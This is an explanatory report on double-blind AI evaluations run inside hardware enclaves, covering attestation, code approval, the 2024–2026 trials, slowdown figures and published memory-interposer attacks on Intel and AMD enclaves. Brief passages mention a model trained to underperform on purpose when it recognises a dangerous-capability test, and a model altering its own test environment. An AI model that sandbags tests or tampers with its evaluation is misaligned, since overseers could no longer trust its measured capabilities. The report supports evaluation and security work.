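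According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud provider and a chip maker would have to work together to break these guarantees. That seems to overstate the protection slightly, because a provider with physical access to the machine might not need the chip maker's help. Asad and colleagues assume that whoever houses the machine won't tamper with the chips, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise says that cloud providers must protect the hardware from physical attack.

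### Two users who distrust each other

With these checks, the agency can safely run its own program on a stranger's computer. In a double-blind test, however, the program handles secrets from both the agency and the model's owner. If the owner wrote the program, it could send the agency's questions to the owner. Attestation would correctly show that the owner's program was running, and the enclave would run the instruction to send the questions like any other. If the agency wrote the program, it could copy the weights in the same way.

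Trask and colleagues explain the solution with a classic puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. One of them launches an enclave running a short public program that waits for a balance from each person, outputs the name of the richer one, deletes everything and shuts down. Both millionaires read the source code and check the attestation before they send their balances.

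If Ana has $3 million and Ben has $5 million, both learn that Ben is richer. Ana also learns that Ben has more than $3 million, and Ben learns that Ana has less than $5 million. The enclave can't prevent this, because it follows from the answer they agreed to compute. If the program also printed the difference, each could work out the other's exact balance, which is why both have to read the program first.

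A simple test could work the same way. A public program would load the model, ask each of the 200 questions ten times, compare the replies with the reference answers and output a total score. The owner and the agency could both read the program to confirm that it never outputs the weights or the questions. If the answers were too long for a simple comparison, the enclave would also need a grading model or would have to send the replies to the agency.

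### When the code is secret too

The millionaires only had to hide two numbers, but the owner and the agency may want to hide some of their code besides the weights and the prompts. The owner's inference code, which uses the weights to turn a prompt into a reply, can reveal the model's design. The agency's code may contain a jailbreak or an unusual scoring method. If neither side will show its code to the other, they can't inspect the program together as the millionaires did.

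The owner and the agency also need their code to work together. Each side can share a harmless mock asset in the same format as the real one, which the other side uses to write and debug its code. The owner's mock model might accept a question and return random words. The agency's mock test might ask for the capital of [country A] in the same layout as its biology questions. If the model has a standard interface, the agency can write its code for that interface and doesn't need a mock model.

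PySyft, software from OpenMined, manages the exchange. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, it handles the submission, approval and execution of each party's confidential code and assets inside the enclave. PySyft runs code only after both parties have approved it. Beers and Toner report that either side could already refuse any computation in the 2024 test with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute.

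To approve code without seeing all of it, a reviewer needs some assurance about the hidden parts. Trask and colleagues note that even secret code consists of small steps that aren't secret. A model's inference code is largely a long series of additions, multiplications and similar operations from public software libraries. The secret is which operations the code uses and in what order.

The owner can redact part of its code if a program inside the enclave confirms that the redacted part calls only functions on an allow-list, none of which can send data out. The agency might see a line that splits a question into tokens, then 300 hidden lines that can only do arithmetic, then a line that returns the reply. It wouldn't learn how the model works, but it would know that the hidden lines can't send its questions to the owner. OpenMined's syft-restrict performs this check.

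The agency can redact its own code in the same way, but its allow-list has to be stricter. Because the agency receives the results, its hidden code could put information about the weights into them without using the network. Trask and colleagues therefore require functions that neither send data out nor leak the owner's intellectual property. The second condition is much harder to define for a list of ordinary mathematical functions, so the owner would probably also want to limit the size and format of the results.

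Allow-listing every function was too difficult in the 2026 pilot because Google's model used proprietary components, and replacing them all would have been a major engineering job. The evaluator knew this and accepted it. An agency with classified questions might not, because a leak to the owner could most easily occur in hidden code that nobody has checked.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic avoid some of the difficulty by running a public, general-purpose model loader in the enclave. The owner supplies the model's design as encrypted data, along with the weights. The loader must already support every operation the model needs, so an owner with unusual proprietary operations would face the same problem as Google did.

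Attestation also works better for a fixed test than for an improvised one. Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, stress that ordinary attestation covers only the state in which an enclave starts. New prompts aren't a problem, because they are data for a program that both sides have already approved. But red-teamers may want to write new analysis code after reading the first replies, which the other side can't have approved in advance.

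Bing and colleagues propose splitting the enclave into two parts. Users can enter any commands in one part, but only the other part touches the sensitive data, under rules both sides have agreed on. The system records what it did and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the record obeyed the rules without revealing the record. Their version on AMD processors slowed the fine-tuning of language models by less than 5% and data analysis by less than 17%. They designed it for those two tasks, and a double-blind test would need its own rules for what the evaluator may see.

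The same limit casts doubt on a suggestion by Trask and colleagues. They speculate that if a powerful model altered its own test environment, the enclave's measurements would no longer match and the test would halt immediately. This would require the enclave to keep measuring itself throughout the test.

### The agency's questions, from agreement to shutdown

For the agency's 200 questions, the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe would go roughly like this:

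1. **Agreement.** The agency and the owner decide which model to test, what results will leave the enclave and who will receive them. The agency might receive all 2,000 replies and the owner only a total score.
2. **Launch.** One of them rents an enclave and starts it with the public software. That party can also turn it off but gets no other special powers.
3. **Attestation.** Each side sends its own nonce, gets a signed report and checks every measurement.
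4. **Mock assets.** The two sides exchange a mock model and a mock test if they need them, and finish writing their code.
5. **Upload.** The owner sends its weights and inference code through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The agency sends its questions and test code through another. They can do this before reviewing each other's code because the software they have just checked won't run anything without both approvals.
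6. **Code review.** Each side reads the other's code, with the redactions, and either approves it or refuses.
7. **Test and results.** The enclave runs the approved code and sends the results to whoever should have them.
8. **Shutdown.** The enclave stops, and the chip destroys the memory key.

The agency can't see the weights, so it may also want evidence of which model it tested. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a signed record that ties the result to hashes of the model and the test, and a public registry where anyone can look up the record. If the owner later ran its public service in an enclave too, customers could check that they were using the same model. The paper includes a prototype on Amazon's enclaves.

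If everything works as intended, the four parties can see the following:

| Step | Model owner | Evaluator (the agency) | Cloud provider | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The general subject of the test | Which model it will test | Nothing | Nothing |
| Launch and attestation | The public software and its measurements | The public software and its measurements | The public software, the type of machine and who pays for it | At most, that someone looked up a chip's certificate |
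| Mock assets | The mock questions | The mock model | Encrypted traffic | Nothing |
| Upload | Its own weights and code | Its own questions and code | The amount of encrypted data, which hints at the model's size | Nothing |
| Code review | The agency's code, except the redacted parts | The owner's code, except the redacted parts | Encrypted traffic | Nothing |
| Test and results | Only the agreed results, such as a total score | The replies, or only the scores | How long the machine runs and how much encrypted data leaves it | Nothing |
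| Shutdown | That the enclave has stopped | That the enclave has stopped | Encrypted remnants it cannot read | Nothing |

The chip maker's column is almost empty, but if the chip maker certified a fake chip, both sides would send their secrets to a machine that didn't protect them. The cloud provider's column shows only what the provider can see without opening the machine.

The model's owner can also be the cloud provider. In the 2026 pilot, Google owned the model, the data centre and the service that verified the attestation. Writing for Google, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the company couldn't see the prompts, and the design supports this. But an agency that wanted to rely as little as possible on the model's owner could ask to use another company's data centre.

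At every step, the owner learns less than it would from an API test, but it still knows that a test is taking place and roughly what it covers. An agency that also wants to hide the subject would need to keep it out of the agreement, the mock questions and the visible code, and the owner might then reasonably ask what it was approving.

### Enclaves as a standing service

Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay double-blind tests more than hardware speed does. A permanently running enclave whose software everyone had already checked would save much of that work. It would resemble an ordinary API, except that the agency would encrypt each question so that only the enclave could read it.

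Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how such a service could protect a model and its users from the cloud provider and from each other. The model's owner encrypts the weights, so it can store them almost anywhere, and puts the decryption key in a key-management service. When an enclave starts, it sends that service its attestation report and a new public key. The service checks the report and encrypts the decryption key with the public key, so only that enclave can recover it. The enclave then decrypts the weights in its protected memory. The agency checks a report from the same enclave, encrypts a question for it and gets an encrypted reply.

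The owner must choose where to run the key-management service. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but a thief who took over the owner's administrator account could change its rules and request the key. The owner could instead build a service on its own machine, which removes that risk but is hard to do securely. A third option is to run the service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. For very dangerous models, the paper suggests keeping the service offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights.

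A "confidential" service can protect the weights, the users' data or both, so it doesn't always hide the prompts. In one version that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the enclave protects the owner's model but not the agency's test, because the cloud provider decrypts each question before passing it to the enclave. The agency should insist that questions be decrypted only inside the enclave and that it can inspect the enclave's source code. If it can't inspect the code, it has to trust the owner not to log the questions.

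The full design is a blueprint, but several companies have built services that protect users' data with enclaves, including WhatsApp's Private Inference and Google's Private AI Compute. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's service and writing a public summary. Google Cloud also runs part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, using Intel processors and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

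Researchers have also built open-source versions. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, includes a prototype chat system that decrypts messages only inside an enclave with an H100 GPU. *OpenPcc* (2026) adds software logs that outsiders can verify and nobody can secretly alter. Its prototype ran Llama-3 8B, a small open-weight model.

The technology for a private API therefore largely exists. Owners may not offer one for their strongest models, though, because they could no longer read prompts to look for misuse. An owner could run its misuse classifiers inside the enclave and let them send out only a warning, as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does, but the warning could reveal the subject of the test. Offering the service only to registered evaluators, with the classifiers turned off, seems easier to justify than offering it to everyone. *The 2026 Singapore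 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a general gap between what secure auditing infrastructure is possible and what is in use.

### Looking inside a model through a controlled interface

If the model answers badly about [organism B], it may lack the knowledge or may have it but not show it, and its replies alone may not be enough to tell which. An evaluator might learn more from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply, but owners rarely share these because they reveal something about the model's design.

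*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes letting evaluators study such signals inside an enclave. The design adds an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", through which the evaluator can request certain internal measurements but not the weights. A second system controls what leaves the enclave, to limit how much of the model anyone could reconstruct. The arrangement has three versions, which distribute trust differently so that more owners might accept one. According to the proposal, the enclave technology is ready for use, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

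The limits on output matter more here than in a question-and-answer test. If each of the agency's 2,000 replies is about 3 kilobytes, they total about 6 megabytes. A model with 744 billion weights at one byte each takes up 744 gigabytes, more than 100,000 times as much. Activations take up far more space than text because a large model computes thousands of numbers for every token at every layer. An evaluator who could export all the activations would have much more material for copying the model.

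Part of such a system already works. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. Pour Demain has proposed an architecture of this kind that would let evaluators record activations, change them to see how the model's behaviour shifts, trace which parts of the model handle a question and measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. For the test, the think tank ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights, in an enclave with eight H200 GPUs. It used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute for studying a model's internal activity, and also demonstrated access controls.

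With the tool attached, GLM-5.1 ran about 33% slower inside the enclave than outside it. Without the tool, it ran only about 7% slower. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave software, attribute the difference to how a GPU receives instructions. Normally the software records the hundreds of operations needed for one token and replays them with a single command. The tool has to run its own code between those operations, so the processor sends them one by one. Each message between the processor and the GPU crosses an encrypted connection, which adds a delay every time.

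These percentages leave out most of the slowdown. In the post's most detailed measurements, a run that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tool alone, about 3.5 times as long, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave, nearly five times as long. That is probably acceptable for a test of 200 questions. McCann-Sayles and Verma think the tool could be faster if it slowed down only the layers under study, but nobody had yet made that change.

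The test shows that the tools run on a very large model. An owner considering the arrangement for an unreleased model would still want evidence that the output controls can stop a skilled evaluator from copying the model.

### Chips that rival governments could trust

An enclave may not satisfy two parties who distrust the chip maker or the country where the machine sits. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding stronger protection to AI chips. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would combine a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor everything going into and out of the AI chip.

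If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secrets inside, including the key used to sign reports. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. The design is meant to resist even governments that control the building. Today's enclaves, by contrast, require trust in the people who house the machine. The design would be fully open source so that each side could inspect it, and all sides would have to accept how the parts were made.

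The guarantee processor could sign statements about what the chip had done without revealing the details. A government might prove to a rival that its new model had scored below an agreed limit on a dangerous-capability test, while keeping the model secret. If both governments wanted it, the chips could also enforce the limit by regularly testing a model during training and stopping the training if its score exceeded the limit.

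A tamper-proof chip would be most useful to the agency if the model's owner were in a country the agency didn't trust. Neither side would need to rely on the other's data centre. They would still have to agree on the test program, because the chip, like an enclave, wouldn't stop the program from leaking the prompts or the weights.

FlexHEGs remain a design. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but several engineering problems are unsolved, and they expect early versions to compromise on security. They noted in April 2025 that Nvidia's enclave features didn't yet support work spread over several GPUs. That obstacle has since become smaller, as Pour Demain's test used eight GPUs.

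A harder problem is that someone could train a model to do badly on purpose whenever it recognises a dangerous-capability test. The chip would then sign an accurate report of a misleading score. FlexHEGs could plausibly help verify that no such training had happened, but Petrie and colleagues consider this very difficult to do without revealing how the owner trained the model.

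## What the enclave trials did and found

Researchers have so far tested parts of the double-blind procedure separately. A 2024 trial used a public model and public questions to find out whether a company and a government body could agree on a test and run it together. A 2025 prototype measured speed and cost. In 2026 two outside evaluators used secret prompts to test a closed Google model, and a think tank tried deeper access on a much larger model.

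| Trial | Model | Test material | Enclave hardware | Real secrets on both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined with UK and Anthropic staff, 2024 | GPT-2 | Five public biology questions | Nvidia H100 on Microsoft's cloud | No |
| *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Four processor cores on Amazon's cloud, no GPU | No |
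| Google with two outside evaluators, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Unpublished prompts about harmful content | One Nvidia H100 on Google's cloud | Yes |
| Pour Demain with Tinfoil, 2026 | GLM-5.1 with about 744 billion weights | Measurements of internal activity | Eight Nvidia H200s | No |

### A rehearsal with public data

OpenMined ran the 2024 trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. They wanted to know whether two organisations with different ideas of what to keep confidential could agree on one computation and enforce that agreement, since they already expected the hardware to work. Neither side risked a secret, because the trial used public substitutes. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, replaced Anthropic's closed models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, replaced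 the institute's confidential material.

Each organisation ran OpenMined's PySyft software on its own small cluster of computers, where it stored its asset and a mock version of it. The enclave ran on a third machine in Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. To connect the three, the organisations had to change their firewall rules to let in outside traffic, which a security team may well refuse to do for a real test. OpenMined has since listed avoiding such firewall changes among the practical problems it works on.

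A researcher then wrote the test in Python, using the mock assets, and submitted it with rules on what could go into the enclave, what could come out and when the code could run. Staff at both organisations read the code and approved it. The enclave received the real model and questions, ran the test, sent the researcher the results and shut down. A shared log let both sides review every action.

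The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the test and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent most of the other 27 minutes putting the test together and approving it. OpenMined attributes the 71 seconds to immature software and says more engineering could speed it up.

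Beers and Toner write that running the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and the questions were in the enclave. OpenMined's figure of 71 seconds is consistent with that, but about a hundred times shorter than two hours. OpenMined's figures are probably more reliable, since it ran the trial and timed it to the second. Beers and Toner may have been giving a loose upper limit for the whole session.

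Neither figure includes the time it took to set up the computers or get permission to take part. OpenMined had planned to judge the trial partly by how long each organisation took to get internal approval, but it did not publish those times. An agency with classified questions and a company with an unreleased model would each need approval from their lawyers and security officers, which could easily take months.

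The trial also exposed information that a real test would have to hide. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture. Beers and Toner add that Anthropic could read the code that fed the institute's questions to the model, so an unusual test method would not have stayed secret. OpenMined reported no score for GPT-2, though a score on five questions would have meant very little.

Some participants found the amount of technical detail hard to deal with. They asked for something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows users that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. Such an icon would save time, but the agency would be relying on whoever wrote the software that displays it. For 200 classified questions, the agency would probably still want its own specialist to check the measurements.

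### Speed and cost without a GPU

The 2024 trial was too small to show how an enclave affects a test's cost or scores. *Attestable Audits*, by a team at the University of Cambridge, reports measurements of both, though on hardware poorly suited to language models. The team chose Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors and don't support GPUs, because a design that worked there should also work on better machines.

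Memory was limited, so the team used a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and quantized it, storing each weight less precisely, in about 4 bits instead of 16. The team then ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (news articles to summarize), and ToxicChat (real user messages, including some jailbreaks).

For comparison, the team ran the same compressed model outside an enclave, once with the same number of processor cores and once on a machine that cost the same to rent. It also ran the uncompressed model on a GPU.

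| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The model ran only about 10% slower inside the enclave than outside it on the same number of cores. The cost per token more than doubled, mainly because the customer has to rent a machine with twice as many cores and leave half of them outside the enclave. The lack of a GPU mattered far more, since the GPU ran the model about 110 times as fast as the enclave did.

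The paper's text gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times the GPU's, but the figures above give about 48 times ($5.80 ÷ $0.12). The lower ratio matches the four-core machine without an enclave ($2.61 ÷ $0.12), so it seems to exclude the enclave's extra cost.

Even the higher ratio would not make the agency's test expensive. If each of its 2,000 replies is about 3 kilobytes, and a token is about four characters, the replies come to 1.5 million tokens. At these rates, the GPU would produce them in about two hours for $1.80, while the enclave would take more than nine days and cost $87. Nine days is a long time if the owner plans to release the model in two weeks. These figures are for a model with 8 billion weights, and one with hundreds of billions would not fit in the enclave's memory.

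Running a model in an enclave doesn't seem to change how well it answers. The compressed model got between 48.6% and 52.6% of the MMLU questions right on the three machines, and with 500 questions, differences of that size can easily arise by chance.

However, compressing the model to fit in the enclave may lower its scores. The uncompressed model scored 58.9%, and its summaries were also closer to the reference summaries. Part of the difference came from how well the models followed formatting instructions. When the team ignored replies in the wrong format, the compressed model's score in the enclave rose to 57.4%. The two versions also ran with different settings, so compression may not explain the whole difference. Still, an agency that tested a compressed model could underestimate how dangerous the full one is.

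In the Cambridge team's design, an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement linking the hash of the full version to the hash of the compressed one. The agency then knows that it is testing a compressed copy of the right model, but it doesn't know how much ability the compression removed.

The prototype's enclave releases only one combined result. This works for multiple-choice questions, but replies that can earn half a point for [partial correction E] would require a grading model inside the enclave. Amazon designs the enclave technology and runs the cloud, so the two sides have to trust it for both. The team suggests running the same test separately on different makers' enclaves, so that readers of the result can choose which maker to trust. But every additional enclave holds the weights and the questions, and a flaw in any one could expose both.

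The team expected that enclaves with GPUs could cut the overall cost to about five times that of an ordinary GPU. Pour Demain's 2026 test, which used such an enclave, found a much smaller slowdown.

### Google's model and other people's prompts

In August 2026, Google announced the first test with real secrets on both sides. The closest precedent was MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI on data that stays in the hospital, run by the AI benchmark consortium MLCommons. MedPerf had already been used to evaluate encrypted medical-imaging models inside Google Cloud's enclaves. Trask and colleagues therefore claim only the first test with mutual secrecy between one organisation's "frontier-class" closed model and another's closed benchmark.

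The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the small, cheap member of a model family from 2025, so "frontier-class" is a generous description. It was still a real commercial secret, whose weights Google had never published. It ran in Google's cloud on a single Nvidia H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, attached to an Intel processor that supports enclaves. PySyft handled the submission and approval of code, as it had in 2024.

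Two evaluators used this arrangement in turn. The first was the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI took its prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, which tests how a model responds to requests for harmful content. The prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

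AVERI used only reserve prompts, which no model had ever processed. This mattered because a prompt that had already gone through some company's API could have been in that company's logs, and an enclave can't undo an earlier leak. MLCommons' suppliers had written the prompts under strict non-disclosure terms. Even the working groups that defined the hazards and the scoring criteria, which included some AVERI representatives, mostly hadn't seen them. (The technical report calls the benchmark version 1.0 in one place and refers to version 1.4 in another, so it isn't clear which edition AVERI used.)

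AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies, and had its own staff score the replies. In the general design in the same report, the enclave sends the evaluator only aggregate scores, but AVERI's approach would suit the agency better. The agency's biologists could read each reply about [procedure A] and award half points where appropriate, and the agency would not have to share its scoring rules. Google gave up little by letting AVERI read the replies, since any paying customer can also read the model's replies. According to OpenMined, Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies.

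The second evaluator, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Trask and colleagues describe this test in much less detail and don't say who scored the replies.

They also omit the scores and the number of prompts for both tests. The pilot shows that the parties could complete the procedure, but the published account doesn't give enough information to judge how safe Gemini is or estimate how long a test of 2,000 prompts would take. The evaluators may have had good reasons to keep the scores private, but it is harder to see what sensitive information a prompt count would have revealed.

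Each of the technical report's 30 authors works for an organisation that took part, and half list Google as an employer. This is normal for an engineering pilot, but it means the published evidence comes from people with a stake in the pilot's success.

Isaac and colleagues present the pilot mainly as protection against contamination, comparing a contaminated model to a student who has already seen the exam questions. They expect the method to become especially important for cybersecurity tests and government bodies. The AILuminate prompts are a sensible step towards those uses, but they are probably less dangerous to read than the agency's questions. A prompt can ask for something harmful, to test whether a model refuses, without containing any expert knowledge, whereas the question about [procedure A] and [organism B] is itself informative. A leak would have spoiled the reserve prompts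 as a test, but it probably wouldn't have taught an attacker much.

### How far the evaluators had to trust Google

Trask and colleagues write that their method gives "cryptographic guarantees" that the evaluator's prompts don't reach the model's owner. Their general description of the method supports this claim better than the pilot does. In that description, anyone can rebuild the enclave's software from public source code, and each participant checks the attestation without relying on another participant or a central service. In the pilot, the evaluators had to rely partly on Google to verify both the software and the attestation.

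The most serious gap was that AVERI could not inspect all the code that processed its prompts, or restrict all of it to an allow-list, because Google's proprietary components stayed in place.

That code could read the prompts inside the enclave but would still have needed a way to send them out. Google's model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without using a network. This probably made a leak less likely, but Google built the operating system, which controls whether a program can also use the network.

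Google publishes that system's source code and the measurements users should expect to see, and outsiders have validated the process that produces the measurements from the code. However, each build uses private signing keys, so outsiders can't reproduce it exactly by compiling the same source. AVERI could check that the enclave was running a version Google had published. To believe that this version matched the source code, it had to trust Google and the outsiders who had validated the build process.

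Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. If an evaluator relies on those services alone, a dishonest operator could approve a report for altered software. The pilot did include Nvidia's attestation tools, which should have provided some separate evidence about the GPU but would not have confirmed what Google's code did with the prompts.

In the pilot, Google might have been able to read the evaluators' prompts without the chip maker's help. Reading data in an enclave is supposed to require the cloud provider and the chip maker to conspire, but Google was both the cloud provider and the company the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts from, and it also checked the attestation.

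Nothing suggests that Google tried to obtain AVERI's few prompts, and doing so would have put its reputation at risk for little gain. The pilot also protected AVERI against accidents better than an API test would have, because the prompts didn't pass through the ordinary logging systems, from which they might have ended up in a training set. Trask and colleagues cite such accidental contamination as a serious problem that contracts and promises not to log may be unable to solve.

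AVERI, the evaluator, carried most of the remaining risk because its prompts were more exposed than Google's weights. The weights stayed in Google's cloud and ran on Google's software, and AVERI received only text.

For classified questions, the agency would need stronger terms. It could ask to verify the chip makers' signatures itself and to use an operating system that it could rebuild. Neither would require changing the model. The proprietary code is the hardest to fix. Google would have to rewrite it using public components, show it to cleared reviewers or find some other way to prove that it can't send anything out. Trask and colleagues leave these improvements for future work.

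### How much an enclave slows a model down

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia blog post, not from the Gemini pilot. OpenMined had also quoted under 5% in 2024 without measuring it in that trial.

Nvidia has since published better results for newer chips. In NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, Blackwell GPUs running with enclave protection reach up to 98% of their normal performance, which is the manufacturer's own best-case figure. Nvidia attributes the remaining loss to a slight delay in starting each piece of work the processor sends to the GPU, and to slower transfer of encrypted data between them. A program that sends many small pieces of work therefore loses more performance than one that sends a few large ones.

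The Pour Demain test, which used the slightly older H200, fits this explanation. The vendor wrote the published account, but McCann-Sayles and Verma include figures unfavorable to their product. The enclave slowed the model by 33% to 38% when Pour Demain's tool for studying internal activity was running.

The tool stops the GPU from replaying recorded operations, its usual shortcut. The post also times a run with the shortcut off but without the tool, which separates the two effects:

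| Set-up | Without enclave | With enclave | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut on, no tool | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11% |
| Shortcut off, no tool | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33% |
| Shortcut off, with tool | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38% |

Turning off the shortcut causes nearly all of the extra slowdown, and the tool's own code adds a few percentage points at most. These times seem to come from a different model, because the post gives GLM-5.1's slowdowns separately. On both models, even ordinary use slowed by more than the 5% that earlier accounts quoted.

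The slowdown makes little practical difference to the agency. If its 2,000 prompts took two hours on an unprotected GPU, an 11% slowdown would add about 13 minutes and a 38% slowdown about 46 minutes. Both are small compared with the time the agency would spend negotiating an agreement.

The Pour Demain test didn't pair a closed model's owner with an evaluator who had secret questions. McCann-Sayles and Verma don't report any attempt to steal the weights through the tool.

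### What a full-scale test would add

A test of a leading closed model would need to protect real secrets while running on multiple GPUs. Of the two 2026 trials, the Gemini pilot involved real secrets but used only one GPU, and the GLM-5.1 test used eight but had no secrets to protect. The largest models may need more than eight. Trask and colleagues note that leading models are growing beyond trillions of weights, and they plan to try clusters of many machines joined by encrypted connections.

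Nvidia's Blackwell systems can already encrypt the connections among up to eight GPUs. Spreading a model over more machines creates more traffic to protect. OpenMined warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about the model even if the messages were encrypted.

The agency would also want a trial with longer and more varied work. AVERI scored replies to prompts that MLCommons' suppliers had already written. Improvised red-teaming, or a test of an AI agent that spends hours on a task using other software, would put more strain on the approval procedure. In the 2024 trial, agreeing on one simple test took most of half an hour. If each new piece of analysis code needed its own approval, red-teamers could spend most of a week waiting for approvals.

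CAISI's research agreement with OpenMined may produce some of this evidence. According to NIST, CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft and its successors to run evaluations, and the findings will inform voluntary standards. However, NIST's examples of what the research might help measure are gains in workforce performance and productivity.

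## Where enclave protection can fail

Chip makers weakened the memory protection in enclaves to make them large enough for modern software. Intel's early enclaves on personal computers could protect only 512 megabytes, but they could detect if data had been altered or replaced with an older copy. The server versions protect up to a terabyte but lack those checks, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail*. Even the compressed 8-billion-weight model in the Cambridge trial, at about 4 gigabytes, would not have fitted in the early enclaves.

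### Attacks through the memory

In the server versions, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same scrambled text, so someone watching the memory can notice repeats and work out secrets without the key. The processor also can't tell whether the data it reads is current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

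An attacker usually exploits these weaknesses by installing an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. The table lists the main published attacks that involve physical access. DDR4 is the older generation of server memory, and DDR5 is the current one.

| Attack | Access needed | Chips affected | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2025) | Brief access to a memory module | AMD server chips | AMD added a check at start-up |
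| WireTap (2025) | Interposer | Intel chips with DDR4 | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Interposer | Intel and AMD chips with DDR4 | Out of scope; Intel recommends a stronger memory mode on newer chips |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Interposer and control of the server's software | Intel and AMD chips with DDR5 | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit and control of the server's software | Intel and AMD chips with DDR5 | Out of scope |

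BadRAM and Battering RAM both make two memory addresses lead to the same place. AMD checks for such duplicates when the machine starts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Battering RAM gets past this kind of check by behaving normally at first and redirecting addresses later. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the vulnerability.

TEE.fail is a more direct threat to a double-blind test because it can steal the key that certifies a machine's attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues took one from an Intel machine that counted as fully up to date, and could then sign a valid report for software running without any protection. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia report as their own, so checking the GPU separately would not have exposed the fraud. They built their equipment for under $1,000, partly from second-hand parts,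 while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

The DDRop attack needs only $159 worth of parts, which an attacker can install in minutes. De Meulemeester and colleagues used it against Intel's TDX, the enclave technology in Google's Gemini pilot. They read a protected machine's memory and then restored the original data, so the machine showed no sign of the attack. They also made their own machine pass attestation as a trusted one. Intel's stronger memory mode would stop an attacker from reading the memory but not from forging the attestation. An agency deceived by a forged attestation would find every measurement correct and send its 200 questions to a machine whose operator could read them.

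Intel and AMD don't dispute these findings. Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was never meant to resist such attacks, and cited a 2021 paper in which it had said so. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position for the newer chips, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix for the same reason. Both companies gave a similar answer to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

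A vendor may still patch a flaw it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that AMD patched even though exploiting it also required physical access. But that flaw was in firmware, which AMD can update. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't update the memory encryption in existing processors, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic.

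### When the model owner runs the data centre

The makers' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who worries mainly about hackers and other customers and can rely on the provider to guard the building. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better, because an attacker has to install something on the machine. In a double-blind test, however, the guards may work for the company from which the agency wants to hide its test material.

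During its pilot, Google had physical access to the server and could have sent a technician to attack it, whereas an outsider would have had to get past Google's security. The TEE.fail and DDRop attacks both require control of the server's software, which Google also had. Neither attack needs the chip maker's help.

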